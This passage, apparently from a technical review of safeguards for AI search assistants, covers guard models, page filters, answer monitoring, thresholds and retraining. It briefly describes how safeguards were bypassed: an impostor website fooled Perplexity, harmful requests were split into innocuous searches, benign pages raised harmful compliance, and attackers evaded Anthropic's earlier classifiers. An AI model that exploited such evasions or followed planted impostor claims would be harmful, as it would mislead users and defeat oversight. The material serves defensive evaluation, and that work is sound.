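On this scale, Wikipedia scored -0.9 and made up almost a third of all rated citations. An operator who allowed only sources that scored above zero would therefore remove the most common source. Bing had the highest scores overall, largely because 28% of its rated citations were to its own domain, bing.com, which scored 6.3. A high average can reflect a few large domains and reveal little about the other sources.

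The ratings also don't cover most websites, a new site has no rating, and a good publisher can still produce a bad article. About half of the ratings were only broad categories, which Zhang and colleagues converted into numbers using each category's average, so small differences in score mean little. Ratings seem more useful for choosing between several sources on the same news story than for blocking sites.

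A language model can judge credibility without a published rating, but it may accept what a page claims about itself. Luo and colleagues built two websites about an invented subject. The first served as the official site. They published the second three weeks later, presenting it as the official one and warning readers not to trust the first. They then asked Perplexity about the subject using eight models. With every model, Perplexity treated the imitation as genuine and warned users about the original. The dates the two domains first appeared would have been better evidence, because the original was older.

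Considering the credibility of sources may still help. *SafeSearch* examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 842 runs. The model failed in 15% of the runs where it discussed credibility and 35% of the runs where it didn't. This doesn't prove that the discussion prevented failures, because the model may have been more likely to mention credibility when a page was obviously bad.

### Safe-search settings and approved domains

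Search engines' safe-search settings mainly hide sexual and other explicit material. Luo and colleagues turned them on for Google and Bing, and both still returned malicious sites. An operator who builds an assistant on a search service should therefore check what its safe-search setting covers, because it may filter explicit pages but not fake download sites.

A stricter option is to let the assistant search only approved domains. This can work well for a narrow purpose, such as a hospital's assistant that might need only the hospital's own pages and a few dozen health sites. An approved list would be impractical for a general assistant, since the queries in Zhang and colleagues' study led to more than 120,000 domains.

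Pages on approved domains also need checking if the domain publishes material from the public. A programming assistant's list would almost certainly include GitHub, so the list alone wouldn't have protected the developer who lost $2,500.

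## Judging the query, the pages and the answer together

An assistant can write a harmful answer even if its query filter and its page filter both made the right decision. Suppose someone asks it to work out a private person's weekly routine. A sports club's fixture list, a school newsletter and a local news story may each be safe to cite, but an answer that combines them could tell a stalker where that person will be and when. Catching this requires judging the query, the pages and the answer together.

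### How acceptable parts produce a harmful answer

An assistant may split a harmful request into several searches that each look harmless. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *COMPASS* that small search models sometimes gave harmful answers even when an automated judge had rated all their searches as safe. A page may also contain dangerous information for a good reason. For example, an encyclopedia article may describe how a past attack worked, and the assistant may turn that description into advice. In other cases, the page contains nothing dangerous, but the assistant adds harmful details it learned in training.

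A complete joint check would need the user's request and earlier messages, the searches the assistant ran, the pages it read, and the answer. A check that runs before the answer is written can only predict what the model will do with the other material.

Shen and colleagues tested filters that check either the searches or the pages, but not both together. They gave openly harmful requests to two small models and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to either block unsafe searches or remove unsafe pages. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated harmful, averaged over three sets of requests.

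| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search, no filter | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Search, unsafe searches blocked | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Search, unsafe pages removed | 45.4% | 22.2% |

Filters that block unsafe searches protect only partially, as Shen and colleagues conclude, but they removed nearly all the harm that searching had added. The remaining rates of harm are close to those without search, because a filter that only skips a search doesn't stop the model from answering from memory.

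### Pages that warn against the harm

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much the page itself contributes to harmful answers, using a test framework called AgentREVEAL. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it). Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, received each request with a page's address, fetched the page and answered. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

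The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with pages that directly helped. Even pages that opposed the act, such as safety warnings, raised it to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues describe this increase as a 25% rise in harmful compliance, but the percentage refers to the average score, not the number of harmful answers. It is also hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so the increase of 0.45 points is more useful.

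The effect depended mostly on the page's subject. When the researchers substituted pages on unrelated subjects, the average score over all pages fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. For two of the models, they also masked the subject-specific words on warning pages, and the probability of a refusal recovered to 65% and 81%. The harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page, so the model must have supplied them. One model refused to write a bomb threat without a page but wrote it when given a page about evacuation procedures, which no page filter should block.

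The effect varies a lot between models. With warning pages, the average score rose by 37% for the four models in Alibaba's Qwen family and by 12% for the other four. Among six commercial models, the rise was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, which four of the six models complied with much less often after reading a warning page.

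The order of events also made a difference. The average over all pages was 2.44 instead of 2.66 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a later message. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on. A search assistant can't easily fetch pages before it sees the request, because it needs the request to search. An operator could have one model search and another write the answer, but the study didn't test that.

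### Pages that contain the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separate a page's subject from its content. (In "RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using retrieved documents.) They put 346 harmful questions to five open models in four situations: with no documents, with Wikipedia text that contained the answer, with text on the same subject that didn't, and with random harmless text. The table gives the share of replies that correctly supplied the harmful information.

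| Model | No documents | Contains the answer | Same subject only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model was far more likely to give the answer when a document contained it, even though the documents came from an ordinary encyclopedia. When three guard models voted on whether each reply was harmful, documents that contained the answer were again the most dangerous. Documents on the same subject clearly raised the rate of harmful replies only for Qwen, though they raised it slightly for Phi.

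This agrees with Nawal and colleagues about unrelated pages but only partly about related ones. The large share of Qwen models in the AgentREVEAL study probably explains some of the difference, and the questions may explain more of it. Those in *RAG-Safety-Bench* require particular facts, and a model that doesn't find them in the documents often replies only that it couldn't find them, whereas it can write a threatening letter without any facts from the page.

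Random documents gave the safest results partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the information. A search assistant whose searches fail would look safe for the same reason. A tester should therefore confirm that the assistant found relevant pages before counting a refusal as evidence that its safeguards work.

There is little evidence on current commercial assistants. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested none because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and the commercial models in the AgentREVEAL study are several generations old.

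### How retrieved text affects a guard model

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* that giving a guard model the pages along with the request, the obvious way to build a joint check, can worsen its verdict on the request. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and had five guards label each query alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. The passages were harmless background, so they didn't change the correct verdict on the query.

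Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = items whose verdict changes when the retrieved text is added / all items

Calculating the flip rate doesn't require labeled data, but a low flip rate doesn't mean a guard is good, because a guard that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. She and her colleagues therefore also report negative flips, in which a correct verdict becomes wrong.

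On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries, and 72% of those flips were negative. Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping on 24% of the queries, and about nine in ten of its flips were negative. So with the passages attached, it missed roughly an extra 19% of all harmful queries.

The researchers ran the same comparison on guards that judge answers, using 54,179 answers from eight models, and found an average flip rate of 8.4%. These answers had no known correct labels, so the researchers read 150 of the flips and judged 64% to be negative. A guard's flip rate on queries did not reliably predict its flip rate on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second steadiest on queries but the least steady on answers, where it flipped about 15% of the time.

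A single passage caused most of the flips, and further ones added few, so length can't be the main cause. In a test with 1,569 harmless queries, the guards flipped on about 14%, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. So the passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query was, much as a higher threshold for flagging would. That reduced false alarms on harmless queries and increased misses on harmful ones.

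She and colleagues tried two remedies. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. The smaller one ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore any retrieved documents lowered the flip rate of three of the five on queries and of all five on answers, but the improvements were small, and the share of negative flips on queries rose for four of the five.

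The second remedy would also defeat the purpose of a joint check, because a guard that ignores the pages can't detect harm that depends on them. An operator who wants to check only the request should leave the pages out.

### A joint check of the request and the page

Nawal and colleagues tested a joint check by giving Llama Guard 3 a harmful request and a related page and asking for one verdict on the pair. In about half of the 577 pairs, the page opposed the harmful act, and in the rest it directly helped. They then kept the same pages but replaced each harmful request with a neutral request for a summary. As a control, they added 488 ordinary trivia questions with matching pages. The table gives the share of pairs that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

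| Request | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral, same pages | 0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Trivia question | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

The guard caught 97.1% of the harmful pairs from the request alone (first column), while the joint check caught 86.1%, with no false alarms on trivia. So adding the page lowered the detection rate, as She and colleagues' results would suggest.

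Checking the request and the page separately would have caught more of both the harmful and the neutral pairs than the joint verdict did. If the operator acted whenever the guard flagged either one, the system would have caught at least 97.1% of the harmful pairs and 45.6% of the neutral ones, with false alarms on 0.4% of the trivia questions. The joint verdict did only marginally better on trivia.

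Part of the drop to 35.0% with neutral requests is appropriate, because a summary of a safety warning is usually harmless. A good joint check should let through most pairs with warning pages and stop most pairs with pages that give direct help. The guard flagged 27% of the former and 42% of the latter, so it made some use of the page, but not enough to separate the two groups.

Low-toxicity queries would probably fall somewhere between the harmful and neutral requests in this test. Nearly all the harmful requests were worded plainly enough for Llama Guard 3 to recognise, but it flagged only 15% of the indirectly worded requests in Karne's study. If low-toxicity queries contain so little evidence of harm, a joint check that relies mainly on the query will also miss most of them.

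A test of a joint check should include all four combinations of harmful and harmless requests with helpful and warning pages. If the guard's verdict barely changes when the page changes, the check is effectively a query filter that uses more compute. The harmless requests should include some on sensitive subjects, since trivia questions are too easy.

### Checking the answer

Checking the answer removes the need to predict what the model will do with the request and the pages. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* measures how often a prompt's label matches the outcome. Seven open models wrote 41,944 answers to about 6,000 prompts, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied with a malicious request. The prompt's label agreed with the answer's label in only 50.46% of the pairs.

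The main reason is that 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. At least 93% of the answers to "malicious" prompts were therefore safe. In two of the four source datasets, the label meant that a prompt tried to override the assistant's instructions, which it can do without requesting anything harmful. Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew one from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven.

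This is the study's argument against blocking prompts, since users would lose safe answers. The argument is weaker than the 50% suggests, because many of the safe answers may have been refusals, and users lose little when a filter blocks a prompt the assistant would have refused anyway. The published totals also imply that about 97% of the harmful answers followed prompts labeled malicious. In this dataset, a perfect prompt filter would have stopped nearly all the harm, but it would also have blocked half the prompts. Prompt filtering wouldn't work as well on low-toxicity queries chosen because filters miss them.

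Classifiers were more accurate when they saw the answer as well as the prompt. After training on these pairs, four of the five classifiers had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with both. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.89. It had trained on complete pairs, so its very low score without the answer doesn't show how well it could have learned to judge prompts alone.

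### Stopping an answer part-way

After the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the area they reached with the full text. For four of the five, most of the improvement came in the first 10%. In principle, an operator could stop most harmful answers early.

A likely reason for the early signal is that refusals and compliant answers often begin differently. The start of a search assistant's answer may be less informative, because the answer could open with neutral background from one page and reach the harmful detail in its last paragraph. The study tested neither search nor low-toxicity queries, and all its models were small, so the one-third figure may not apply to search answers.

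It also didn't run a monitor that stopped answers, so we don't know how many harmful answers such a monitor would let through, or how much harmful text users would see before it stopped the rest. A working monitor would have to check at fixed points, such as every 50 words, because there is no way to tell when an unfinished answer is one-third complete. The operator could hold back the first part until the first check, which would delay the answer slightly.

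*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by having the model write answers that made sense only to someone who knew the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it.

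Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the new one in 226,000. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run.

The researchers then cut the computation needed to 3.5% of the earlier system's by checking in two stages. The first classifier monitors every exchange and adds very little computation because it reads numbers that the assistant's model already computes. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the two-stage system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

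These results show that checking every answer in context can take little computation, but not that it would work as well for a search assistant, which must handle many more kinds of harm, most less clearly defined than weapons. The first-stage classifier also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually lacks.

The best evidence on answers based on web pages comes from Nawal and colleagues, who had Llama Guard 3 judge each finished answer together with the request. The share of harmful answers that got through fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. The filter also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of answers written using a web page, compared with 7% to 9% of those written without one. All the requests in this test were harmful, so the false positive rate for ordinary questions could be much lower.

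The choice of guard also matters here. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers to questions about fraud, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flagged 15% and 16%. But ShieldGemma flagged 34% of the answers about explosives, more than either of the other two, so it isn't simply more lenient. Its rate on fraud may be low because none of its four policies specifically covers fraud.

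### Training the search model

Instead of adding a check, a developer can train the model to search and answer safely. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *SafeSearch*, a separate project from the test of unreliable pages with the same name. They developed it because training a model to search well can make it less safe. On two of three test sets, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B they trained only for accuracy gave harmful answers about twice as often as the original model did without search.

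Their method mixes about 79,000 ordinary questions with 12,000 harmful requests. The model earns a reward for correct answers to the ordinary questions. For a harmful request, the main version uses the following reward, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting:

reward = 0.5 × [*A* + 0.01 × (*v*₁ + 0.9*v*₂ + 0.81*v*₃)]

*A* is -1.5 if the answer is harmful. If the answer is safe, *A* is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, so the model gains more by offering a safe alternative than by refusing outright. Each *v* stands for one search and is 1 if the search was safe, -3.5 if it was unsafe and 0 if the model didn't run it. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 earns 1.51 after two safe searches. The same answer earns 1.49 if the first search was unsafe.

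The difference is tiny, but the training program attaches it to the search itself, so the model learns which step to change. Without the search term, 8.9% of answers on the first test set below were harmful, instead of 2.2%.

| Harmful answers, Qwen-2.5-7B | No search | Search, trained for accuracy | Search, trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | 16.2% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
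| StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| WildTeaming | 81.7% | 87.3% | 1.9% |

This is a reduction of more than 90% on every set, and the model answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before. Blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe pages lowered the accuracy-trained model's rates by only a few percentage points. The training reduced harmful answers by 45% to 76% in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

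The same judge model scored the answers during training and in the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Shen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B with a different judge and found harmful answers in 20.0% of cases, about two-thirds fewer than the 57.8% for a model trained only for accuracy. They were promoting a rival method, which gave harmful answers in 18.0% of cases, and other details of their set-up also differed, so the change of judge may not account for the whole gap between their results and the original ones.

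The trained model also searched much less. On the first test set, it ran a search for 22% of the harmful requests, down from 73%. Searching less is sensible when the request is openly harmful, but it wouldn't help with a harmless-looking query that leads to a bad page, because nothing in the query would lead the model to skip the search. The experiments measured harmful answers, not harmful citations, and used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains few of the scams and impostor sites found on the open web.

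### Comparing the options

The options differ in what they can detect and when they add delay.

| Option | What it sees | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and each page | Each part alone | One short check, plus one per page | Before the answer starts |
| Joint check on the request and each page | Both, but not the answer | One long check per page | Before the answer starts |
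| Check on the finished answer with the request | The whole outcome, but not the cited pages | One check, plus the cost of writing answers that it rejects | Until the answer is complete |
| Checks during the answer, with the request | The answer so far, but not the cited pages | Repeated checks, though two stages can make them cheap | Short, if the operator holds back the first part |
| Training the model | Whatever the model reads and writes | High at first (Zhan and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors), then almost none | None |

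For most search assistants, the best-supported combination is to screen pages before the model reads them and to check the answer, together with the request, as the model writes it. Neither check can replace the other. In Ou and colleagues' audit, at least 36.5% of the queries led to a flagged page although no detector flagged the query or the answer. A model can also read a harmless safety page and add harmful details of its own.

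A joint check on the request and the page is harder to justify at present, because the same guard caught more when it judged them separately. It might become worthwhile with a guard trained on such pairs, including harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Training the search model would add protection at almost no running cost, but only a developer who can change the model's weights can do this.

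## Setting thresholds and keeping the filter up to date

Lowering the query filter's threshold catches more harmful queries, but it also blocks many more harmless ones, because most low-scoring queries are harmless.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a search assistant receives one million queries, of which 1,000 are harmful. At its current threshold, the query filter blocks 40% of the harmful queries and 1% of the harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless queries follow bell curves of the same width, these two rates determine the corresponding rates at every other threshold.

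| Harmful queries caught | Harmless queries blocked | Extra harmless queries blocked per extra harmful query caught |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9,990 | 25 |
| 600 | about 34,000 | about 120 |
| 800 | about 109,000 | about 370 |
| 900 | about 214,000 | about 1,050 |

To catch 90% of the harmful queries, the filter would have to refuse more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Real scores are less regular, but as the threshold moves down into the range where most harmless queries lie, the filter usually refuses more of them for each additional harmful query it catches.

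Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested a filter that can show the same effect. It blocks a query if the probabilities that the assistant's own model gives to possible first words of its reply resemble those for known harmful requests. The researchers normally set the boundary to include 90% of the known harmful examples. Widening it to include 99% lowered the filter's average accuracy from 96.6% to 77.7%. A wider boundary can't make the filter miss more harmful queries, so accuracy must have fallen because it blocked more harmless ones.

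The researchers also expanded the filter with examples of attacks it had missed. Detection of similar attacks rose from 42.0% to 93.5%, while the false positive rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. Lowering the threshold would usually cause many more false positives for the same gain in detection, but the expanded filter would still block about 32,000 more of 999,000 harmless queries. In a separate test on one model, its detection rate fell from 96% to 48% after the researchers optimised the attack against it.

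With some guard models, the operator can barely choose a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When its false positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. An operator who needs a low false positive rate should check how a guard performs at that rate, since its performance at the default setting may not predict this.

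### Harmless requests with alarming words

Some harmless requests are much more likely to be blocked than others, which an average false positive rate doesn't show. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or kill time at an airport. The questions come in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, most of them made with small edits, because a model that accepted everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

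Llama 2, a Meta chatbot from 2023, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which the model reacts too strongly to particular words. Low-toxicity attacks exploit the reverse problem, in which a harmful prompt gets through because it lacks such words.

Guard models from 2026 do considerably better:

| Guard | Harmless prompts | Wrongly blocked |
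|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | XSTest | 4.0% |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% |
| PGuard, several versions | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench, a similar test | 6.1% to 15.4% |
| PGuard, several versions | Real text queries | 3.7% to 5.1% |

The first figure comes from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), the second from the same team's *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), and the last two from *PGuard* (2026). Both LR-Guard and Arbiter compare the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt with the most plausible harmful one. They differ by two prompts out of 250 on XSTest, so this is no reason to prefer either. LR-Guard also missed 4.5% of the unsafe prompts, and Arbiter missed 3.0%.

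A guard that does well on XSTest may still flag many harmless prompts elsewhere. The same version of LR-Guard wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. A version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16% of them, which suggests that different labelling standards caused part of the problem. An operator's policy may differ from a guard's training data in the same way.

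The filter also performs poorly on professional questions. Lee and colleagues tested it on harmless questions about security, medicine and law. The filter's error rates depend on which model the assistant runs on, because it uses that model's probabilities.

| Assistant model | Security | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
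| Qwen2 7B | 8.8% | 13.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

With Llama 3, the filter wrongly blocked only 0.13% of 1,500 general questions, instructions and maths problems. It wrongly blocked about one in 25 medical questions, a rate about 30 times as high. An operator who tested it only on general questions would miss this problem.

### Guards that overblock and guards that miss

*TRACE* compared 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models tended to overblock. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were among those that tended to miss unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocking 9.1% of the safe ones.

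Many papers report only an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. On the *TRACE* prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 70 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 had 67, but one would mainly annoy users by blocking harmless requests and the other would mainly let harmful requests through. An operator who saw only the scores might think the two guards were nearly interchangeable.

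F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 in *TRACE*, at 91. If it had the same error rates on one million queries, 1,000 of them harmful, it would catch 904 harmful queries and block about 91,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the queries it blocked would be harmful.

A guard can also block too much on one kind of material and too little on another. ShieldGemma's larger version overblocked in *TRACE*, but ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing in the test of answers about fraud described earlier. Operators therefore need to measure both how often a guard blocks harmless queries and how often it misses harmful ones, using queries like their own.

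### Adding a second check

Instead of lowering the query filter's threshold, the operator in the first example could add a check on the retrieved pages. Suppose that, of the cases that get past the query filter, the page check catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful cases caught | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Query filter | 400 of 1,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 |
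| Page check | 420 of 600 | about 4,945 of 989,010 |
| Both | 820 | about 14,935 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, the query filter alone would have had to block about 123,000 harmless queries to catch 820 harmful ones. Adding the second check catches the same number while blocking far fewer harmless queries, because it uses evidence that the query doesn't contain. Even so, about 95% of the blocked queries are harmless.

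The result depends on the 70% catch rate, which must be measured on cases that the query filter missed. If the two checks tend to miss the same cases, the page check might catch only 30% of the remaining 600, or 180, and the total would fall to 580. Testing the page check separately on all 1,000 cases could hide this overlap. If it also caught all 400 cases that the query filter catches, its catch rate would be 58%. Someone who assumed that the two checks failed independently would then expect them to catch 748 cases together, instead of 580.

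Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks on the same inputs. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 - *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 - *m*₂))

If the checks are independent, *ρ* is 0 and only the first term remains. Here *m*₁ is 0.60 and *m*₂ is 0.42, so independent checks would together miss 25.2% of harmful cases. The two checks actually miss 42% together, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69.

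In this overlapping case, the query filter catches nothing that would otherwise be missed. Removing it would leave the total caught at 580 and reduce the number of harmless queries blocked from about 14,935 to 4,995. The only benefit of keeping it would be to avoid running some searches.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found something similar when they tested seven defences around the chatbot Vicuna. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time with no defence. A guard model reduced this to 3% and one other layer reduced it to 65%, while the remaining five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, so even its effectiveness depended on the type of attack.

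The unhelpful layers can still cause false refusals. The researchers combined error rates measured one layer at a time and predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. That gap is a good reason to test the complete system as well as its parts. Ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals, because the researchers used test sets intended to expose false refusals.

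### Measuring each layer's own contribution

An assistant may refuse a harmful request because a guard blocked it or because the assistant's own model declined to answer. Published results often credit both to the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the model never receives the request, so a tester can count exact copies of that message as guard blocks and then count the model's refusals among the rest. The guard's share is

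guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

They put 100 harmful requests at a time to systems that used WildGuard, a guard that reads only text.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
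| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in a real system, because a deployed guard never receives the undisguised request. It can occur in a study if the software passes the benchmark's original text to the guard by mistake, and Zhang and colleagues found code that makes this mistake easy.

The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. To measure what a layer adds, the tester has to run the same queries with and without it.

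For a search assistant, the tester should record separately whether the query filter blocked the request, the page check removed a source, the model refused, the answer check stopped the reply, or the search found nothing relevant. The tester can then switch off one layer at a time to see which harmful cases only that layer catches and which harmless queries only it blocks.

### Choosing the test queries

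The test should include types of attack that nobody used to train or adjust the filter. Randomly splitting one collection of prompts isn't enough, because both parts will contain the same tactics. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor retrained on six new threats in turn. Its F1 score on the sixth threat was 69 after training on the first five, and 97 after training on the sixth as well. A test limited to the first five threats would not have revealed this weakness.

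The tester also needs harmless queries on the same topics as the harmful ones, so that a filter can't do well by blocking a whole topic. A second harmless sample should come from ordinary traffic, to measure how many users the filter would turn away. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their layers to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but found that the rate differed on other harmless collections.

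Both harmless samples have to be fairly large. If a filter wrongly blocks 10 of 1,000 queries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example with one million queries, that range means roughly 5,000 to 18,000 people refused. XSTest has 25 prompts per type, so a single error changes that type's rate by four percentage points.

### Retesting after an update

Updating the assistant's model can change the error rates of a filter that reads the model's internal activations, like the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, even if the filter itself is unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of such filters to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version.

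In the first nine tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In nine more tests, which used different kinds of update and a different input format, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. On one million mostly harmless queries, that rise would mean wrongly blocking about 151,000 instead of about 10,000.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common accuracy measure, is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by at most 0.0058 in these tests, because an update can raise all the scores together without changing their order. Since this measure did not reveal the change in error rates, testers have to check those rates at the threshold in use.

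To fix this, Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and moved the threshold until the model again flagged 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. But the stored set needs protection. When they replaced 1% of it with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

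Resetting the threshold controls only false positives, so the operator also needs labelled harmful queries to check what the filter now misses. The flip rate, here the share of stored queries whose verdict differs between the old and new versions, is also useful. People can then read only the queries whose verdict changed.

### A guard updated in production

Sangfor regularly retrains its guard to stop new threats. Ming and colleagues report that 15 new threats got past it between April and June 2026, and that a largely automated process fixed 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which the company passed to its human team after two failed attempts to fix it. Before the automated process was introduced, the team handled three or four threats a month.

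Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work:

1. People confirm that the guard has a new weakness and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless ones cover the same topic.
3. The system checks the labels, then keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones.
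4. It trains a fresh copy of the guard on the examples kept from all rounds so far.
5. It releases the new version if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

Retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold can't do.

| | Harmful caught, before | Harmful caught, after | Harmless blocked, before | Harmless blocked, after |
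|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original guard's problem with role play was overblocking, which collecting only missed attacks would not have revealed. The easy examples in step 3 also matter, because training on only the difficult ones in the gambling round left the false positive rate at 8.8%.

Losses on older threats were small. F1 on the first threat, requests rewritten in classical Chinese, fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over the next three rounds and ended at 96.2. The largest single-round loss on a general benchmark was 4 points, on a dataset from OpenAI, and the guard later recovered most of it. An extra training stage in the fifth round raised F1 on every threat the guard had already learned but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on the unseen sixth threat. The release rule couldn't detect this loss because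 it covered only known threats.

The rule also misses gradual decline, because it compares each version only with the one before. A guard could lose 4 points in each of three rounds and pass every time. Comparing each new version with the best earlier result as well would prevent this.

Most of the evidence comes from Sangfor's own traffic and test sets, but the final guard also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets that the researchers built from other people's published attacks of the same types. The guard handles only single requests and single exchanges, so these results don't cover attacks spread over a conversation.

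### Responses other than blocking

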